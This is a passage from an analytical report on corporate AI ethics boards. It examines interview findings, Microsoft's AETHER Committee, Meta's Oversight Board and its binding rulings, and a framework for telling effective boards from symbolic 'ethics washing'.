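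Six of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed said enforcement was difficult, especially where the board could not stop a tool. Four worried that an organisation could use governance as marketing. One said that even ambitious ethics staff would fail without a budget, realistic plans and real authority. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, which summarises an earlier interview study, likewise concludes that companies often talk about AI ethics but rarely give their ethics teams enough resources or power.

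Two participants, from finance and health care, were exceptions. They said their organisations would not compromise on governance even when it was expensive, because patients and customers came first and the organisation's reputation depended on them. This concern gives less protection to people who are not the organisation's patients or customers.

### What gives a board influence

Ten of the 17 participants thought that AI governance should fit into an organisation's existing procedures, making this the most popular condition for success. A bank, for example, already employs people to check the models it uses for lending, and can ask them to check AI models too. Developers then know whom to approach, and the reviewers don't have to persuade anyone that their work is necessary.

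*Minimum Viable Ethics* describes some technology companies that followed a similar path, adding an ethics review to the privacy, security and accessibility reviews that every product already had to pass. At first, the new review was sometimes optional, and one employee remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. It later became compulsory, with the support of senior managers. Teams that knew a review was coming had to think about possible harms beforehand.

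A board also needs to know which AI projects exist, or it can't follow a rule to review them all. About half of the 49 people in the financial interviews thought it important to have a complete list of the organisation's AI projects, but only about a quarter of the organisations seemed to have one. Technology companies also often kept poor records of their models, and sometimes nobody fully understood a model because the people who built it had left.

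Fitting an ethics board into existing procedures may narrow its focus, though participants said little about this. A board that becomes part of a company's risk department may gain the power to stop a product, but it may also come to consider only whether the product could cost the company money.

Ethics staff in technology companies found that regulation was their most effective argument, and one said that a single lawyer could override any number of reluctant executives. But as teams spent more time on legal compliance, they had less for problems the law did not cover. One team that had worked on explaining AI decisions to users moved to compliance. An employee who worked on fairness said that a fix had almost no chance of getting done if it would seriously hurt the product and there was no legal risk in the near future.

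The other arguments that worked had similar limits. Ethics staff could present a harm, such as a chatbot's tendency to make things up, as a flaw in the product, and product teams would often agree to fix it. This works best when many users notice the flaw. One engineer wanted to improve local news and discussion for small communities, but the product team resisted because the small amount of content involved wouldn't affect its main targets. During a crisis, such as a tense election or a press scandal, ethics staff briefly had much more freedom to change products, though some of the harm might already have happened by then.

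The next condition Hadley and colleagues recorded was support from leaders, which had six mentions, and three people thought it mattered most. Leaders can provide money and staff, and employees pay more attention to a review when they know their boss cares about it. A receptive staff and an existing culture of regulation also had six mentions each.

This support can disappear. One technology worker said that an ethics team's work could be "wiped out overnight" by people in power. Companies laid off several participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* before or after their interviews. At one company, a senior AI ethics employee lost their job and a colleague took on some of the work without extra pay. Three of the people Hadley and colleagues spoke to also thought that ethics roles were vulnerable in a weak economy. A board that depends on a friendly executive's protection could lose its influence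 without any change to its rules.

### What happened to Microsoft's committee

Microsoft's AETHER Committee is one of the few internal boards whose development outsiders can follow over a decade. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, founded it in 2016 with the company's president, Brad Smith, and has chaired it. Newman's 2020 case study of the committee's early years is based partly on interviews with leaders, including Horvitz, according to VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice*. The study is therefore a good source on what the committee was supposed to do, but a weaker one on how much it achieved.

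The committee had seven working groups, on subjects such as bias, safety and sensitive uses of AI. *Research summary* (Wright, 2020) says that employees in any department could raise a concern through a channel called Ask AETHER, and the committee then wrote a report for senior management. This let junior staff reach executives without going through their own managers. Newman thought the involvement of top executives was one of the committee's strengths.

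The committee's influence on the most controversial decisions is harder to judge. In 2019, Microsoft won a $10 billion cloud computing contract with the US Department of Defense. The committee did not publish an objection, though it apparently raised a policy concern at a meeting of executives that year. VentureBeat reports that it also helped to write Microsoft's internal policy on defence contracts and had a role in policy on the use of face recognition in a federal prison. So it may have affected the terms of such work without deciding whether Microsoft should do it. Wright thought in 2020 that the committee's real impact was still unclear.

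The committee's most lasting product seems to be a procedure for reviewing sensitive uses of AI. Eric Horvitz's website's *Aether Committee* explains how it worked. In the committee's first year, a working group proposed that Microsoft should give a product special review if its use or misuse had a significant probability of doing any of the following:

- causing someone serious physical or psychological injury
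- harming someone's legal position or opportunities in life, such as access to credit, a job or health care
- restricting someone's human rights.

Reviewers discussed each case in detail, compared it with earlier decisions and wrote guidance for the product team. They took new or difficult cases to the whole committee. If questions remained, the committee consulted the company's senior leaders, often giving them several options with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Eric Horvitz, who chaired the committee, reports on his website that these reviews led Microsoft to turn down some customers' requests and limit others. This is his own account, but it describes business that the company gave up, and most boards can't point to any.

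The criteria concern harm to people rather than to Microsoft, and they cover misuse as well as intended use. Because they focus on injuries to individuals, a product that slightly harmed each of several million people, for example by making public debate a little less honest, might not meet any of them.

In 2019, the committee helped create a separate Office of Responsible AI, which took over the reviews and manages the internal standard that Microsoft's developers have to follow. By 2020, Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* described the committee as advising senior leaders and the office as putting the company's policy into effect. According to Microsoft's training material on responsible AI, the company's senior leadership team makes the final decision on the most sensitive, novel and significant cases.

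Although the committee no longer runs the reviews, it arguably lost little power, since it had always been essentially an advisory body. A procedure that belongs to a permanent office is also harder to neglect than one that depends on people with other jobs. The change let Microsoft review more cases than a committee that met once a month could have examined carefully. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, or nearly nine a week. Over 30 per cent of them concerned AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

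The AETHER Committee now concentrates on new problems. It brings together experts from across the company for studies that last weeks or months, and shares the results with senior leaders. Two of these studies covered GPT-4 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot months before they became generally available. By contrast, one participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* found that product teams usually thought about responsible AI only at the very end of development, and therefore concentrated on fixes still possible at that stage. An early study gives the company time to make deeper changes but doesn't require them.

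Microsoft's experience suggests that a company may need both a permanent office to review a steady stream of products and a committee to think about unfamiliar ones. But Microsoft is only one company, with far more money and staff than most, and nearly everything outsiders know about the arrangement comes from Microsoft or its employees.

### How would anyone know whether a board works?

Nearly everyone Hadley and colleagues interviewed found it hard to define success for a board. Four people in health and finance said their organisations tracked figures such as the number of reviews, approvals or registered tools, but none of the participants could say what figure would count as success. Two of the boards had not yet decided what to measure.

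Each measure that participants mentioned can improve for the wrong reason. A board can approve more tools by being less careful. One financial board counted the problems that developers had failed to fix by the deadline, but it could lower that number by finding fewer problems. Another relied on a lack of public failures, which might mean that the board had prevented them, that the organisation had been lucky, or that the public had not found out. One participant suggested a strong reputation and the absence of lawsuits, which are measures of risk to the company.

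Two people wanted to count the mistakes that reviewers caught before release, and one health board already planned to judge itself partly by that count. This measure is closer to what matters but still ambiguous. If a board catches 30 serious mistakes in its first year and ten in its second, it may be doing very well because developers learned from the first 30, or badly because the reviewers became tired or friendly with the developers. To tell which, somebody would have to re-examine a sample of the tools the board approved.

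Companies often judge employees by how much code they write or how efficient they are. One participant said that people who work on responsible AI are often among the first to lose their jobs because they do poorly on these measures. An employee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that a warning about possible harm is less persuasive than a promise to contribute 20 per cent to the team's main target by September.

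Setting a numerical target may not solve this, because people may find an easier way to meet it than the intended one. Some of the people McCormack and colleagues interviewed had seen this happen with information security certificates. Companies linked bonuses to certification, so employees had a financial reason to do the minimum or even lie. Auditors sometimes discussed their findings with the company before writing an official report, which gave the company a chance to influence the result. If members of an ethics board received a bonus for completing reviews on time, they would probably do so regardless of what they had found.

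The financial companies in the older interviews had made no more progress. Only three of the 49 participants said their organisation measured whether staff followed its AI principles. Their measures included how many people had attended training and how many projects had gone through a self-assessment. A few others hoped to measure how fair or explainable the algorithms were, which would be more informative.

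*Minimum Viable Ethics* contains a more promising idea, which is to record how often a company goes ahead despite a warning. Suppose a bank's board issues a warning whenever a new version of a lending model turns down creditworthy women noticeably more often than creditworthy men. If 40 versions trigger the warning in one year and managers use 30 of them unchanged, the board clearly has little influence. If managers use only four out of 40 unchanged the following year, the board has probably gained some.

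This measure is cheap, and it is about decisions rather than paperwork. It would also have been useful at the company that added a fairness measure to its testing system. But it covers only the harms the board has thought of and knows how to measure, and the bank's analysts could stop the warnings by changing their definition of "creditworthy". The bank would still need to check whether more women who could repay a loan were getting one.

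## What has Meta's Oversight Board shown about binding outside review?

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company that created it, which the boards at Google, Axon and Microsoft could not do. Its rulings are binding only on whether a particular post stays on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, and Meta has apparently obeyed every one. The board can only advise on the rules behind those decisions, and in January 2025 Meta rewrote some of the most important rules without consulting it.

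Writers on AI ethics boards often cite Meta's Oversight Board because few comparable bodies exist. Its members are outsiders, a separate trust pays for their work, and Meta has promised in advance to carry out their rulings. The board also publishes its reasoning, so researchers can study it without Meta's permission.

### How Meta set it up

The law professor Kate Klonick observed the board's design team from inside the company and described its work in *The Facebook Oversight Board*, a 2020 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. Mark Zuckerberg had announced the plan in November 2018, after years of pressure from journalists, campaigners and users for Facebook, as Meta was then called, to account for how it policed speech. Klonick thought the board could give users a right to a proper procedure when the company removed their posts. The article came out before the board had decided any cases,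 so it is good evidence about the board's design but not about how well that design worked.

Klonick was blunter about the company's motives in a podcast six years later, *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). She said Facebook was in a "reputational hole" and had little to lose. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor who sits on the board, agreed that the board came out of a crisis. Facebook was facing the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of its users' data, and people said its carelessness had contributed to the massacre of the Rohingya in Myanmar. Klonick recalled that some of Meta's most senior managers had opposed the board but came to like it, partly because it does difficult thinking for the company's policy staff.

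Meta funds the board through a trust that it cannot revoke. The trustees oversee a limited liability company, which employs the board's staff and has contracts with the members and with Meta. The members decide the cases. As Meta describes the rules, its employees and their spouses cannot be members, and Meta cannot remove anyone from the board. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own, according to *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security article by one of those first members.

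This structure protects the members much better than Google's or Axon's did. Meta's managers can't dismiss members over a ruling or take back the money that pays them. The board as a whole is less secure, because Meta is still the trust's only contributor.

### One case from appeal to response

According to the Oversight Board's website (2024), a user who disagrees with Meta's decision about a post can appeal to the board after going through the company's own appeals process. Meta can also refer cases. The board selects a few cases and asks whether Meta's decision was consistent with the company's policies, values and human rights commitments. Meta must carry out the ruling unless doing so could break the law.

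In January 2023, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened political opponents in a speech streamed on Facebook. Users reported the video, but Meta left it up because it considered the speech newsworthy. The case then went to the board. Yoshino told Frazier and colleagues that Meta's position was arguable, since the threat was one passage in a long video and it was debatable whether talk of taking a bat to people amounted to incitement. The board looked at the whole record, including past violence, and ordered Meta to remove the video.

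The board members knew that Hun Sen could respond to the ruling by shutting down Cambodia's internet or banning Facebook from the country. Meta removed the video anyway. However, it declined the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months, which would have affected much more of what a head of government could say to his followers than the single speech covered by the ruling.

In its most famous case, the Oversight Board used a binding ruling in another way, making Meta state a rule and apply it while leaving the content of the rule to Meta. The company had suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board agreed that Trump had broken the rules by praising the rioters, but found that an "indefinite" suspension was itself against the rules. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty. Columbia Journalism Review quoted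 a prediction in *Vanity Fair* that Zuckerberg would let the six months run out, but the company announced a two-year suspension the month after the ruling.

### Rulings and recommendations

Before joining, Yoshino repeatedly asked whether the board's decisions were binding, because a board that existed only for show would not have been worth the time. Yoshino now thinks the board's recommendations have mattered more than its binding decisions. Many of the Meta decisions that the board overturns are simple mistakes that the company would have corrected if anyone had looked properly. In one case, a post showed a curtain with a caption about "self-hanging curtains". The picture and caption together encouraged transgender people to kill themselves, which Meta's rules clearly prohibited. The ruling applied only to that post, but the board also asked whether Meta trained its moderators to recognise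 hatred disguised in this way, and a good answer could affect thousands of posts.

Meta has to respond publicly to each of the board's recommendations but doesn't have to accept them. Yoshino's best example of a recommendation Meta accepted is the labelling of manipulated media, which it adopted after the board reviewed an altered video of President Biden.

The board's size and record are fairly modest. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) listed 20 members in July 2026. The board had published more than 200 rulings in a little over five years, out of millions of requests, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. A ruling can take months.

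The total number of recommendations comes from Meta. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says the company had responded to 326 of them by 31 December 2025. It is harder to establish how many Meta has carried out:

- Two board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, say that Meta has adopted about 75 per cent wholly or partly, "by the Board's count".
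- An undated counter on the board's website says that 60 per cent of more than 250 recommendations are implemented or in progress.
- Meta's summary of its own report gives no percentage.

The counts may be from different dates, and "adopted in part" is a looser test than "implemented". MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* states the 75 per cent as fact, but the figure seems to come from the board. None of these percentages comes from an independent researcher.

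Even an accurate percentage would be a poor measure of the board's influence, because it gives a minor change to a help page the same weight as a new policy on hate speech. A board could also raise the percentage by recommending things the company already planned to do. Turner reports that, on the board's advice, Meta improved the notices it sends to users whose posts it has removed after a government reported them as illegal. Over a year, the rate of notification rose by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram. These figures also come from Meta, but they are more informative because they measure a change that users would notice.

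### What the critics say

Wong and Floridi's 2022 article is probably the fullest academic assessment of the board as an institution. They credit the board with making content moderation more transparent, achieving reforms through its recommendations, and being willing to interpret its powers broadly and overrule Meta. They also find that it has a narrow remit, limited effect and too little diversity.

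Wong and Floridi's most interesting criticism is that Meta controls how widely each of the board's rulings applies. When the board rules on a post, thousands of similar posts may still be online. Meta decides which of them are similar enough for the ruling to apply, and whether applying it is technically feasible. Wong and Floridi want the board to have more say over its own precedents, and want users to be able to invoke them in later disputes.

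Klonick dismisses the complaint that the board hears too few cases, arguing that even if it takes only one in 100,000, many of the others are plain errors that Meta is happy to reverse. Klonick also found the board's recommendations more useful than expected. This is a good answer to critics who expect the board to handle individual complaints, but it doesn't answer Wong and Floridi's point about precedent. A court that hears few cases depends on lower courts to follow its rulings, whereas when the board rules against Meta, Meta decides how the ruling applies to everyone else.

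A more basic objection is that the rulings aren't really binding. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that they "technically bind no one" and that the board exists at its creator's whim. The board interprets international human rights law, though no state has authorised it to do so. Schuett and colleagues call the rulings binding because of Meta's legal commitments, while the Harvard article requires the kind of authority a court has. No one has yet seen what would happen if Meta refused to comply, because, in Yoshino's words, Meta "has never betrayed us on that".

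Some critics also suspect that the board protects Meta from regulation by making the company look responsible. Yoshino replied that there was no evidence of this, and that the board had not slowed the European Union's Digital Services Act. This reply is reasonable but limited, because nobody can know what laws other legislators might have passed without the board.

### The decision Meta made without it

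In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced the largest change to Meta's content policies since the board began work. The company ended its US fact-checking programme and weakened hate speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ users. It also stopped looking for many kinds of violation and waited for users to report them instead, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* describes.

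Meta had sometimes asked the board for advice on major policies, but Engadget reports that it did not this time. In a statement quoted in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*, the board later complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The board made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess whether the changes could have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in conflict. According to The Daily Wire's *Meta Oversight Board Fumes As Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives*, Meta promised to respond within 60 days.

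At the same time, the board was still ruling on individual posts. It ordered Meta to remove some that contained racist slurs and allowed the company to leave up others about transgender people's access to bathrooms. Meta later asked for the board's opinion on expanding Community Notes, in which users add context to posts, beyond the United States, but it had already decided to adopt the new approach.

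Axon's board resigned over a broken promise to consult it. The Oversight Board drew most of its authority from rulings that Meta continued to obey, rather than from being consulted, so its members had more to lose by leaving. Binding powers may therefore help a board survive a serious defeat and keep doing useful work. But a company can obey every ruling and still move the decisions it cares about most out of the board's reach.

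### Who pays

Meta had given the board more than $280 million by April 2026. In 2024, it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Meta cut its funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for the next two years and told members it might stop paying after 2028, and that staff were expecting layoffs.

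In May 2026, board co-chair Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta had added enough money to keep the board running through 2028, but did not give the amount. MediaPost, citing Reuters, reported the amount as $13 million, less than half of what Meta had earlier promised for a single year.

The irrevocable trust prevents Meta from punishing the board by taking money back, but it doesn't oblige Meta to add more. A board that will need new money in two years has a reason to avoid annoying its only funder. There is no sign that this has made the Oversight Board less critical of Meta. It publicly criticised the January 2025 changes, and the founding member who wrote for Just Security says the funding has not compromised its independence. But members are not the best judges of that, and a board can grow more cautious without anyone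 intending it.

The obvious remedy is for the board to work for another company as well, but Meta has control over that too. In autumn 2025, the board began talks with Meta about working for other companies, which would require changes to its legal documents. Meta had not agreed as of April 2026, Engadget reported. The board's members had received confidential briefings about Meta's systems, and Meta was competing with the AI companies they wanted to advise.

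### The case for similar boards at AI companies

Board members spent much of 2026 arguing that AI companies should accept oversight like Meta's. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, board member Nossel complained that Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models set out how they should behave but gave users no rights, appeals or remedies if a model behaved badly. Anthropic wrote the standards and would also judge whether it had met them. Nossel wanted outside experts to review those judgements and publish their reasons, but admitted that the Oversight Board's own powers are "sharply limited".

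Yoshino and Lemos set out the most detailed conditions. They accept that legislation is necessary but think it will always be too slow on its own. They also credit Anthropic with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint company directors, though they object that its governing agreement is secret. Meta's board meets many of their conditions only in part:

| What Yoshino and Lemos ask for | Does Meta's board have it? |
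|---|---|
| Decisions that bind the company | For individual posts, but not for policies |
| Public responses to recommendations | Yes |
| Funding the company cannot withdraw | For money already in the trust, but not for future payments |
| Control over its own membership | Yes, though Meta chose many of the first members |
| Members from many regions and cultures | Partly, since North America and Europe still have too much weight, according to a founding member |
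| Standards the company cannot change for its own convenience | Partly, since Meta writes the content rules, but the board also applies international human rights law |
| Published decisions with reasons | Yes |

The founding member adds two conditions that Meta's board clearly doesn't meet. Several companies should share the cost, perhaps through an industry fund. The overseers should also be able to act on emerging risks before anyone gets hurt, because a body that responds only to individual cases after the harm is "structurally too slow for AI".

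In October, the board made its case directly to AI companies in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). According to Sina Finance's (2026) summary of the letter, any overseer must have a diverse membership, not work in isolation and be independent of the companies it oversees.

These people know more than almost anyone about how binding outside review works, and they are frank about some of its faults. They also serve on the board they are speaking for, and it needs new sources of money. Nossel denied pitching the board's services to Anthropic, but the board has held private talks with AI companies. By July 2026, none had publicly shown any interest, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

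Meta originally hoped that other platforms would join its Oversight Board. Klonick spoke to several that had considered setting up their own boards but decided against it, mainly because their reputations weren't suffering as badly as Meta's. Yoshino told Frazier and colleagues that competitors also saw the board as too closely tied to Meta, worried about their secrets, and did not want to give Meta the credit, and that they could read the board's published opinions for free. He concluded that a shared board would need several companies to fund it from the start, and predicted, with regret, that AI companies won't set one up until they face a crisis of their own.

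### Would it work for a model release?

The Oversight Board judges posts after publication. A board meant to prevent serious harm from a new AI model would often have to decide before release, using evidence that only the company holds. Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that the technical questions differ but argue that the problem of restraining private power is the same. Their argument holds for the structure they recommend, because independent members and secure funding would help any board, but binding decisions are harder to transfer to a board that reviews AI models.

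One difficulty is expertise. Frazier, the podcast's host, pointed out that deciding whether a post urging people to kill themselves should stay up is fairly easy, but finding people with the knowledge and time to judge a major decision about AI is very hard. Meta's board consists largely of experts on speech and human rights. In 2026, it sent prompts to ten AI models and examined whether their answers restricted free expression. The board didn't need confidential access for this study, but the models were already in use.

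*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI governance from the same year, two of which focus on outside specialists who test AI systems. These specialists could supply evidence that a board lacks. Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that gives beginners "substantial help" in making a biological weapon. Evaluators find that beginners complete nine of the 20 steps in a safe practice exercise with a search engine and 12 with the model. A board of lawyers couldn't have run this test, but it could decide whether three more steps count as substantial help, publish as much of its reasoning as safety allows and interpret the promise the same way next time. The Oversight Board made a similar judgment when it decided whether Hun Sen's threat counted as incitement.

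The board would also need a standard. Human rights law has been useful to Meta's board because it contains decades of argument about when a government may restrict speech. That law recognises a right to life, but it doesn't establish whether a company may accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster. The Trump ruling suggests a partial solution. A board could refuse to approve a release until the company had publicly stated how much risk it would accept, and then hold the company to that limit. The company could still choose a reckless limit.

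Timing is a more serious problem. If the Oversight Board takes three months to restore a wrongly deleted video, the user loses three months of views. If a company had to wait three months for permission to release a model, it could lose customers to a competitor, so it would press for faster rulings or a narrower remit for the board. A ruling after the release could come too late, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. Meta's board can decide some cases more quickly, but a board that reviewed model releases would have to be involved while engineers were still testing the model.

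Model releases would be easier to review than content disputes in one respect. Meta's board can examine only a tiny fraction of the disputes it receives and has to rely on Meta to apply its rulings to the rest. An AI company makes far fewer major releases, so a board with enough staff could review every one. The company would then have less opportunity to interpret precedents itself.

Confidentiality doesn't rule out outside review either, since Meta has briefed its board privately for years. But those briefings are one reason Meta has hesitated to let the board advise its competitors. A board shared by several AI companies would know the secrets of all of them, and each company would have to trust it not to disclose them. Separate boards would avoid this problem, but each would depend on one company for funding, as Meta's does.

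The hardest thing to predict is whether a company would obey. Most of the Oversight Board's rulings cost Meta almost nothing, because a single post doesn't affect its profits. The Hun Sen ruling is the best evidence that Meta will accept a real risk to its business, but even then Meta removed the video as ordered and refused to suspend his accounts. An order to withhold a model that had cost a company billions of dollars would be a far more severe test, and Meta has never given its board power over a decision that large.

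## How can an outsider tell an effective board from a symbolic one?

The best evidence that an AI ethics board works is a record of what the company did differently because of it. Outsiders seldom see such a record, so Biddle and colleagues suggest looking for signs that the board has power inside the company. Their test helps expose boards that exist only for show, but a board can sometimes do good without power, and a company can still mislead the public even if its board is powerful.

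### Intention or behaviour?

Critics accuse a company of ethics washing when it advertises a commitment to ethics that it does not live up to. The term comes from "greenwashing", which means making misleading claims about the environment. In April 2024, a search of the academic database Web of Science found only 20 English-language documents with the term in their titles, abstracts or keywords.

Biddle and colleagues compared the definitions in 18 works. In each definition, a company signals that it cares about ethics, but its behaviour or intentions do not match the signal. The most common mismatch, found in 11 works, is that the company fails to meet its stated commitments. Seven works mention false or exaggerated claims. Eight mention a wish to head off regulation, and seven mention a wish for good publicity.

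Some definitions cover both a company's purpose and its conduct. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) describes companies that use the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation, without committing to ethical behaviour. In a definition quoted by the Carnegie Council, the purpose is to justify pressing ahead with harmful systems. *Corporate Sincerity* (Rozeboom, 2025) argues that a company is sincere when the values it expresses guide what it says or does.

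A company's motives affect how much blame it deserves, but outsiders can rarely establish them. Executives may not say publicly whether they want a board to prevent harm or to impress regulators. Biddle and colleagues therefore judge companies only by their observable behaviour. By this standard, a company with sincere leaders can be guilty of ethics washing if its board achieves nothing, while one that set up its board for publicity can be innocent if the board works.

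The behavioural standard measures a company against its own claims. A company that behaves badly but never claims to be ethical is not ethics washing. If a company promises only to obey the law, it meets the standard by obeying the law. Biddle and colleagues do not say how far a company must fall short of its claims to count as ethics washing. They suggest considering both the size of the gap and the harm it could do, since exaggerating the safety tests on software that could get someone wrongly arrested is worse than most exaggerations.

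A company's public language is weak evidence of how it behaves. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website by July 2025. Only 16 used the word "ethics" or a related word, and the one that used it most was about a new compliance officer whose previous job title had included it. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that there was significant ethics washing. The count shows that OpenAI preferred to talk about safety, but a company could use either word and still test its products carefully. Supporting the charge of ethics washing requires comparing such statements with technical practice, which they recommend that other researchers do.

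### Bietti's warning to the critics

Accusations of ethics washing can become careless. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) agrees that technology companies misuse the language of ethics, but objects when critics respond by dismissing ethics itself, which Bietti calls "ethics bashing". One example is human rights expert Philip Alston's joke at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics".

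The revised version of Bietti's article, in *Technology Ethics in Action*, describes three mistakes critics make. Some treat law and ethics as alternatives, although people who write and interpret laws have to make moral judgements about what the law should protect. Some say we need justice instead of ethics, although any serious ethics includes justice. And some confuse moral reasoning with the self-interested politics inside companies. Someone who calls an ethics board a sham is making a moral argument, so they can't consistently claim that moral arguments are worthless.

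Harcourt (2026) warns in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that criticism of AI can hide our own responsibility for the values and behaviour of AI systems.

Bietti, however, makes three moral arguments against the boards. The first is that they do little good, because the company pays for the work, limits it and makes the final decision. In June 2020, for example, IBM announced that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition software. Bietti attributes this to political pressure after the death of George Floyd, not to IBM's internal ethics procedures.

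The second argument is that moral reasoning loses much of its value when a company decides in advance which conclusions are acceptable. A board might be free to ask whether face recognition works equally well on Black and white people, but not whether the police should use it at all. Even well-meaning members may then never reach the more important question. It may therefore help outsiders to find out what a board is not allowed to discuss.

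Bietti's third argument applies even to boards that do some good. A respected board can make a disputed product seem acceptable, so people stop considering alternatives such as a ban. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe whether people would have campaigned for a ban if the board had not existed.

Bietti concludes that corporate ethics work is largely a façade and wants it done outside the companies, without their funding. The argument relies on a few well-known examples, so it is better grounds for suspicion than for a claim about most boards. Bietti also allows for exceptions, which an outsider needs some way to recognise.

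### What gives a board power

Biddle and colleagues define an "ethics office" as any part of an organisation that works with other parts to align the development or use of AI with ethical values. They call an office symbolic if it advertises itself as promoting such values but does not. Their main claim is that an ethics office is more than symbolic if and only if it has organisational power.

*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings, Lee and colleagues, 1971) attributes a department's power to how much other departments depend on it, not to its manager's personality. A department has power if it meets three conditions, each to some degree.

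**The board helps the company cope with uncertainty.** An AI company doesn't know exactly how people will use a product, whom it will hurt or how regulators will react. An ethics board helps if it influences decisions about what to develop and release, since those decisions determine which risks the company takes. This condition is nearly circular, because the theory is supposed to explain power, and influence over decisions is already a kind of power.

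**An effective board is hard to replace.** If the company could get the same help from its lawyers or a consultant, it would have less reason to listen to the board. Members need to understand ethics and know enough about AI to notice when a technical choice could hurt someone. They also have to work well with engineers, who may care more about being first to market than about careful discussion.

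**The board is central to the organisation's work.** Its work must be connected to that of many other teams, and the company's main business must suffer quickly and substantially if the board stops working. A board could become central by checking every product before release. The company could also place ethicists in its development teams or have its ethics office run compulsory ethics training. Biddle and colleagues think many ethics offices fail this condition, because companies have closed them without obvious disruption.

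The theory is a reasonable guide to what to look for, but the evidence for it is mixed. *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (Saunders, 1990) tested it using questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities, and found partial support for a modified version. Universities are also very different from AI companies, where a chief executive may be able to abolish a department quickly.

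### Where the power comes from

A company will depend on an ethics board only if it has a problem the board can help solve. Biddle and colleagues describe three kinds of pressure that could create such a problem.

Customers might put pressure on an AI company by refusing to buy a product that had not passed an ethical review, or campaigners might organise protests. But campaign groups often have little money, and customers rarely know what happens inside an AI company.

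Governments can also apply pressure. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and requires high-risk systems to pass assessments before companies sell them. An ethics board can help a company comply and avoid penalties. Regulators can demand information that customers can't get, but may be weak in countries where politicians rely on technology companies for campaign money.

Senior managers, large investors and workers who are hard to replace can also put pressure on the company. They could threaten to leave or withdraw their money if it ignored its ethical standards. However, managers and investors usually have a financial interest in the products a board might want to stop.

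In all three cases, the board gains power by protecting the company from trouble, so it will have a much harder time gaining power over a danger that nobody else has noticed.

### Powerful boards that still mislead

A company can engage in ethics washing even when its ethics office has real influence. Biddle and colleagues describe three such offices that let a company overstate what it does.

An **under-resourced** office does its job sincerely but is too small for the organisation. It might assess early research projects but have no time for finished products. It might make systems easier to explain but lack the staff to work on the company's other stated values, such as privacy.

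A **selectively committed** office enforces its principles only when convenient. For example, the company normally requires an ethical review before release but skips it when a team might miss an important deadline. The people involved may honestly believe that the product is safe.

A **co-opted** office promotes some values while helping the company do wrong elsewhere. For instance, it might make sure that research participants give informed consent, but also use its authority to cover up misconduct that would be expensive if made public. This type is the most dangerous of the three because the office's good work makes people less likely to suspect it.

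### What to ask

Biddle and colleagues offer 22 questions, in three sets, for journalists, auditors, regulators and other investigators. The first two sets test whether an office is symbolic. The third helps detect offices that are under-resourced, selectively committed or co-opted.

| What to find out | Some of the questions | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Does the office really work on ethics? | Which values does it promote, and are they specific to this company? Does it set requirements for product teams and justify them by those values? Can staff report problems in confidence? | The office's charter and records of its dealings with other teams |
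| Does it have power? | Which projects need its approval? Has it ever refused one? Do other teams follow its decisions? What would go wrong for the company without it? | Legal requirements and evidence of how teams carried out its guidance |
| Can it monitor the company, and can others monitor it? | Does it have enough money and staff? What are its members' qualifications? Who assesses its work? Can the company dismiss its members? Can employees criticise the company freely? | Budgets, staff numbers and procedures for collecting information |

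Investigators can put these questions to the company, read its documents or observe its work. They can also ask it to keep a particular promise and see what it does. Biddle and colleagues do not provide a scoring system, so two investigators could weigh the same answers differently.

Biddle and colleagues also argue that a company that advertises its ethics has a duty to answer such questions in good faith. If it gives detailed, favourable information about the first two sets, investigators have good reason to think the office is not symbolic, but if it can't or won't answer satisfactorily, they have good reason to suspect ethics washing. Because this duty comes from the advertising, Biddle and colleagues leave open what silence would mean at a company that had not advertised its ethics. They also accept that a silent company may be taking ethics seriously.

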